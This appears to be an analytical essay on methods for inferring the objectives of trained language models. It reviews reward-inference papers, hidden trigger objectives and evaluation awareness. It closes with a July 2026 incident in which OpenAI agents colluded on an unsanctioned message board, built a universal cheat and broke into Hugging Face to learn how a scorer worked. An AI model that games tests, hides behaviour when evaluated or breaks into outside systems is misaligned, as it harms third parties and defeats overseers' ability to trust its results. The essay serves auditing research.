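A reply consists of many tokens, but these researchers treat it as a single action. The prompt is the state, the whole reply is the action, and there is no next state to plan for. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, proceed as follows:

1. Take a baseline model and train a copy of it on a known reward. In their main experiment the reward comes from a toxicity classifier, and less toxic text earns more.
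2. Give both models the same prompts and collect a continuation of about 20 tokens from each.
3. In every pair, treat the trained model's text as the preferred one.
4. Turn each text o into a list of numbers φ(o), and look for weights θ such that the reward R(o) = θ·φ(o) ranks the preferred texts higher.
5. Compare the fitted reward with the classifier, and train a new model on it to see what happens.

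The fitting step uses the Bradley–Terry formula, the two-option version of the logit formula, with a fixed rationality parameter. In utility elicitation the model picks one of two outcomes, but here nobody chose between the two texts in a pair. The pairs reflect everything that training changed about the model's writing, so the fitted reward can also pick up side effects, such as a blander style.

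### Four methods and their scores

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so Bou and colleagues estimate a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single set. They split the data into five rounds and update the distribution after each. The resulting reward ranked 75% of pairs correctly for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. In a second experiment, on helpfulness, the figure was about 73% for both.

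The main test was to train the baseline model on the average inferred reward. This reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. But training on the reward from the first round alone led the model to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but have almost no content.

Bou and colleagues take the narrowing of the distribution over reward weights as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking. By their measure, the distribution fitted over five rounds is far narrower than one fitted in a single round, but the measure sums the narrowing across all the weights. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, and if the reward has one weight for each, a typical weight's standard deviation is only about 16% smaller. More data also narrow the distribution in a model of this form, even if the model is wrong.

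Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, argue that an observer learns little from easy pairs of texts. Their failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning finds pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and requires the preferred text in each to score higher by a wider margin. They prove that these extra requirements leave fewer rewards that fit. However, the true reward may be among those excluded, because it may give almost equal scores to two texts that are almost equally toxic.

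They collected 20,000 pairs for each of four small models. After a model was retrained on the inferred reward, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% for a standard IRL reward and 4% for the true reward. They also measured how far the inferred scores were from the true ones using STARC, a distance that ignores differences in scale and starting point. It is 0 if the two sets of scores agree and 2 if they are opposites. For example, if three texts have true scores of 1, 2 and 3, an inferred reward that swaps the top two has a distance of 1.

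In Patel and colleagues' results, the version that finds failures without outside labels has the highest distance, at 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.69 to 0.71 for standard IRL, although they state that it has the lowest. Only the versions that used true labels to find failures came closer than standard IRL, at 0.63 to 0.67, and an auditor would not normally have those labels. The version without labels was still the best at classifying texts, which shows that a reward can sort texts well and be a poor copy of the one used in training.

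In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) aim to describe a model's reward in terms people can read. Their method, Obj-Disco, uses copies of the model saved at successive points in training, called checkpoints. A second language model examines how replies to the same prompts change between checkpoints and proposes an objective in plain words, such as "Increase response length and verbosity". Other language models score the replies against that description. Obj-Disco selects the proposal that best accounts for the reward and checks that its scores follow a regular trend over training. It then repeats the process on prompts where the unexplained part of the reward is largest, until it has as many objectives as the user asked for. Obj-Disco needs the reward scores, which an outside auditor may not have.

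Chen and colleagues tested Obj-Disco by training a new model on the objectives it discovered, then dividing the true reward that model earned by the true reward earned by a model trained on the original signal. The ratio was consistently above 90%, but it depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If an untrained model averaged 8 and a fully trained one 10, the untrained model would already score 80%. Chen and colleagues also asked people which of four models' replies was most like the original model's. Participants chose the Obj-Disco model 36% of the time, a model trained on objectives from a simpler method 27%, and the base model 21%. So the discovered objectives capture some of the original signal, but less than the 90% figure might suggest.

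Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, want to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend, for example by padding its answers because the reward model favours length. They assume that training changed the baseline model π₀ into the trained model π_E according to

π_E(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the baseline, not the rationality parameter. Rearranging gives

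R(x, y) = β log[π_E(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

If the trained model gives a reply three times as often as the baseline does, the reward for that reply is 1.1β plus a constant for the prompt. Calculating the constant would require summing over every possible reply. Beigi and colleagues avoid this by training a reward network to pick the trained model's reply out of a set with four baseline replies. The constant is the same for all five, so it cancels. This step needs only text sampled from the two models.

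Across five reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. When GPT-4 compared replies from new models trained on the reconstructed rewards with replies from the original trained models, the new models won 46% to 49% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean that GPT-4 could not tell which was better. A standard technique that trains directly on the pairs, without constructing a separate reward, did slightly better, so closely copying a model's behaviour does not prove that its objective has been recovered.

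Beigi and colleagues look for reward hacking by breaking the reconstructed reward into features and identifying those that contribute unusually strongly in known examples of hacking. These features separated hacked replies from normal ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method needs about 100 to 500 examples, so it works for kinds of hacking that people have already recognised.

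| Method | Data | How it infers the reward | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Auditor (Bou and colleagues) | Paired texts from a baseline and a trained model | Distribution over weights, updated in rounds | Retraining lowers toxicity as the true reward does | Similar reduction; 75–77% of toxicity pairs ranked correctly |
| Failure-aware IRL (Patel and colleagues) | 20,000 such pairs per model | Stricter margins on pairs that the reward gets wrong or nearly ties | Retraining, and distance from the true scores | 6% toxic after retraining, against 4% with the true reward; distance better or worse than standard IRL, depending on the version |
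| Obj-Disco (Chen and colleagues) | Checkpoints and reward scores | Objectives in plain words, chosen one at a time | True reward earned after retraining | Above 90% of the original |
| Contrastive IRL (Beigi and colleagues) | Texts from both models, and known hacked examples for diagnosis | Network that picks out the trained model's reply | Correlation with the true reward, retraining, and detection of hacking | Correlation 0.81–0.89; 46–49% wins; detection 0.86–0.91 |

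### The reward in training and the objective in use

All four studies use a reward from training as the correct answer when checking the objective they infer. Bou and colleagues make a broader claim, describing their framework as a way to verify what language models are "truly trying to achieve".

Retraining a language model on an inferred reward shows that this reward is a good substitute for the original on similar prompts, but not that the model it was inferred from represents the reward or chooses its words to obtain it. Similarly, if a pupil prepares for an exam by practising on marked papers, somebody could reconstruct the marking scheme from enough of her answers and use it to teach another pupil to write similar ones. They still would not know whether she wants good marks, likes the subject, or has memorised phrases that usually score well.

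The equation that Beigi and colleagues use gives a high reward to whatever the trained model does more often than the baseline. If training left the model with an unrelated habit, the reconstructed reward will include it. The reconstructed reward may therefore be a better guide to the model's behaviour than the original. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same behaviour, and say they need one that faithfully explains the change in behaviour, not the exact reward used in training.

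There is also evidence that the training reward is only one influence on the trade-offs a model makes. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, told models how many stars, from one to five, a speaker would privately give a friend's cake. The models then picked what the speaker would say from eight phrases, four descriptions and their negations. The researchers fitted a utility function that psychologists had developed for polite speech:

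U = ω_inf U_inf + ω_soc U_soc + ω_pre U_pre

The three terms stand for informing the listener, making the listener feel good, and being seen to strike a particular balance between the two. In eight training runs, which combined two base models, two sets of feedback and two training algorithms, the weights on these terms changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of base model seemed to affect the final weights more than the feedback or the algorithm. If so, knowing exactly what the developers rewarded would not be enough to work out the model's trade-offs.

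Telling commercial models to be informative or kind also changed their inferred weights in the expected direction, and more sharply than similar instructions change people's. These weights therefore describe a model under a particular instruction, much as the rankings that Trhlik and colleagues elicited describe a model in a particular deployment context.

### An objective that the sample never shows

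Suppose a model writes politely unless a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and the phrase appears in one of every 100,000 prompts. A random sample of 20,000 prompts has an 82% chance of not containing it. If the sample does not contain it, the inferred reward will be the same whether or not the phrase changes the model's behaviour, and retraining on that reward will not show whether it does. A better statistical method would not help, because the sample is equally likely in both cases.

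Some of the methods cannot represent a trigger even when it is in the sample. The rewards that Bou and colleagues and Patel and colleagues fit depend on the text but not on the prompt. If a trigger made the trained model's text the more toxic one in a tenth of pairs, a reward with a single weight for toxicity would describe a model that always favours politeness but sometimes makes mistakes. The same thing happens when an observer pools choices made in hot and cold states. Failure-aware IRL would give the triggered pairs extra weight, while Bernheim and Rangel would ask whether there are grounds to discard them. The contrastive method and Obj-Disco take the prompt into account, so they could represent the trigger if the analyst's prompts contained it.

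Bou and colleagues studied a related case, inserting irrelevant keywords into prompts to test whether an audit could pick out the affected outputs. The uncertainty of their inferred reward did this well, scoring 0.86 to 0.88, whereas an ordinary toxicity classifier scored close to chance. But the uncertainty mostly reflects how unusual a text is. They report a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty and distance from the training texts, and much of this follows from the formula, since the variance of a weighted sum with uncertain weights grows as the features become more extreme. The uncertainty is therefore useful for flagging odd inputs, but the auditor must still have such an input to test, and the method might miss a trigger that leads to ordinary-looking text.

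Researchers can test how well auditors find a model's objectives by planting one. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Marks and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a model, then asked separate teams to discover it with interpretability and prompting tools. This audit had a known answer, unlike an audit of an ordinary model. But the teams knew there was something to find, whereas the auditor of a commercial model doesn't know this and has to decide when to stop looking. Chen and colleagues object that such studies look for a single known objective, while developers often cannot anticipate everything that training will produce.

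Obj-Disco's own case study used a model trained on a publicly available reward model for helpfulness. Obj-Disco reported a misaligned objective, such as greater permissiveness in discussing illegal acts, in 58.8% of 34 trials. Checking a fixed list of 15 objectives did so in 44.1%, and the simplest method never did. A single run of Obj-Disco would therefore miss the problem about two times in five, though at least one of three independent runs would find it 93% of the time. Interpreting a positive result also requires knowing how often the method reports a misaligned objective when the reward is harmless. The misaligned behaviour appeared in ordinary dialogue, so the method did not have to find a trigger first.

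Sometimes the audit itself may be the trigger, because a model can recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. If a model never broke a rule when it recognised a test but broke it 10% of the time otherwise, that rise would reduce the rate of violations testers observe from 9.8% to 7.9%, even though the model behaved no better outside the tests. If it recognised every test, testers would see no violations. Counts based on a model's written reasoning would also miss any recognition it does not write down.

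A reward fitted to test outputs has the same gap, because "follow the rule" and "follow the rule when tested" predict the same data if the model recognises every test. Evaluation awareness also differs somewhat from the smokers' cues, because a test can change what the options lead to. Deleting a file in a simulation harms nobody, so a model that does it only when it believes it is in a simulation may rank outcomes the same way in tests and in real use. An auditor could examine outputs from real use, or steer the model's representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

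### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype not intended for release. The agents broke in even though they knew that an automated scorer would judge their work.

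METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days in total, focusing on events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts showing the agents' reasoning and actions. They also had the agents' messages to one another. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

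METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*), rather than by stealing the answers. The order of events supports this. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Since they could already produce answers, they had little need to steal them, but they needed to know how the scorer would treat the answers they produced. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22%.

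Other accounts of the break-in give different motives. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published before METR's report, describes it as an attempt to steal solutions, and Fortune describes it as an effort to cover up the cheating. The break-in is consistent with all three motives. The transcripts and messages help to choose between them because they contain what the agents wrote while planning. This is probably better evidence than an explanation given afterwards in answer to a question, but written reasoning can still leave out a cause, as when GPT-4.1 explained its choice of partner without mentioning the switch from a man to a woman.

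METR's "seemed" is therefore appropriate, and the circumstances of the investigation give further reasons for caution. Readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quote METR as saying that time was short, so it relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, including one that had played a minor part in the incident. METR called the analysis "substantially misleading" in one case because it did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive, but found no specific evidence that the analysing model had understated this on purpose. Some readers also object that OpenAI could redact the report, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise.

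Even if METR is right about the scorer, understanding it was presumably a means to something else. The agents might have studied the scorer to get a high score, complete the task, or win the approval of whoever read the results. Not every agent went along with the plan, and one wrote that the activity was malicious and that it should avoid it.

The test may have helped trigger the behaviour. Readers cite METR's estimate that agents could not exploit roughly 30% to 40% of the target programs in the intended way, so an honest attempt at those tasks could not succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also cheated on coding tasks with impossible requirements. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the model that drove the attack only solvable tasks, or by telling it exactly how the scorer works, and checking whether it still tried to break in. METR could not run either experiment because OpenAI had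 deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either.
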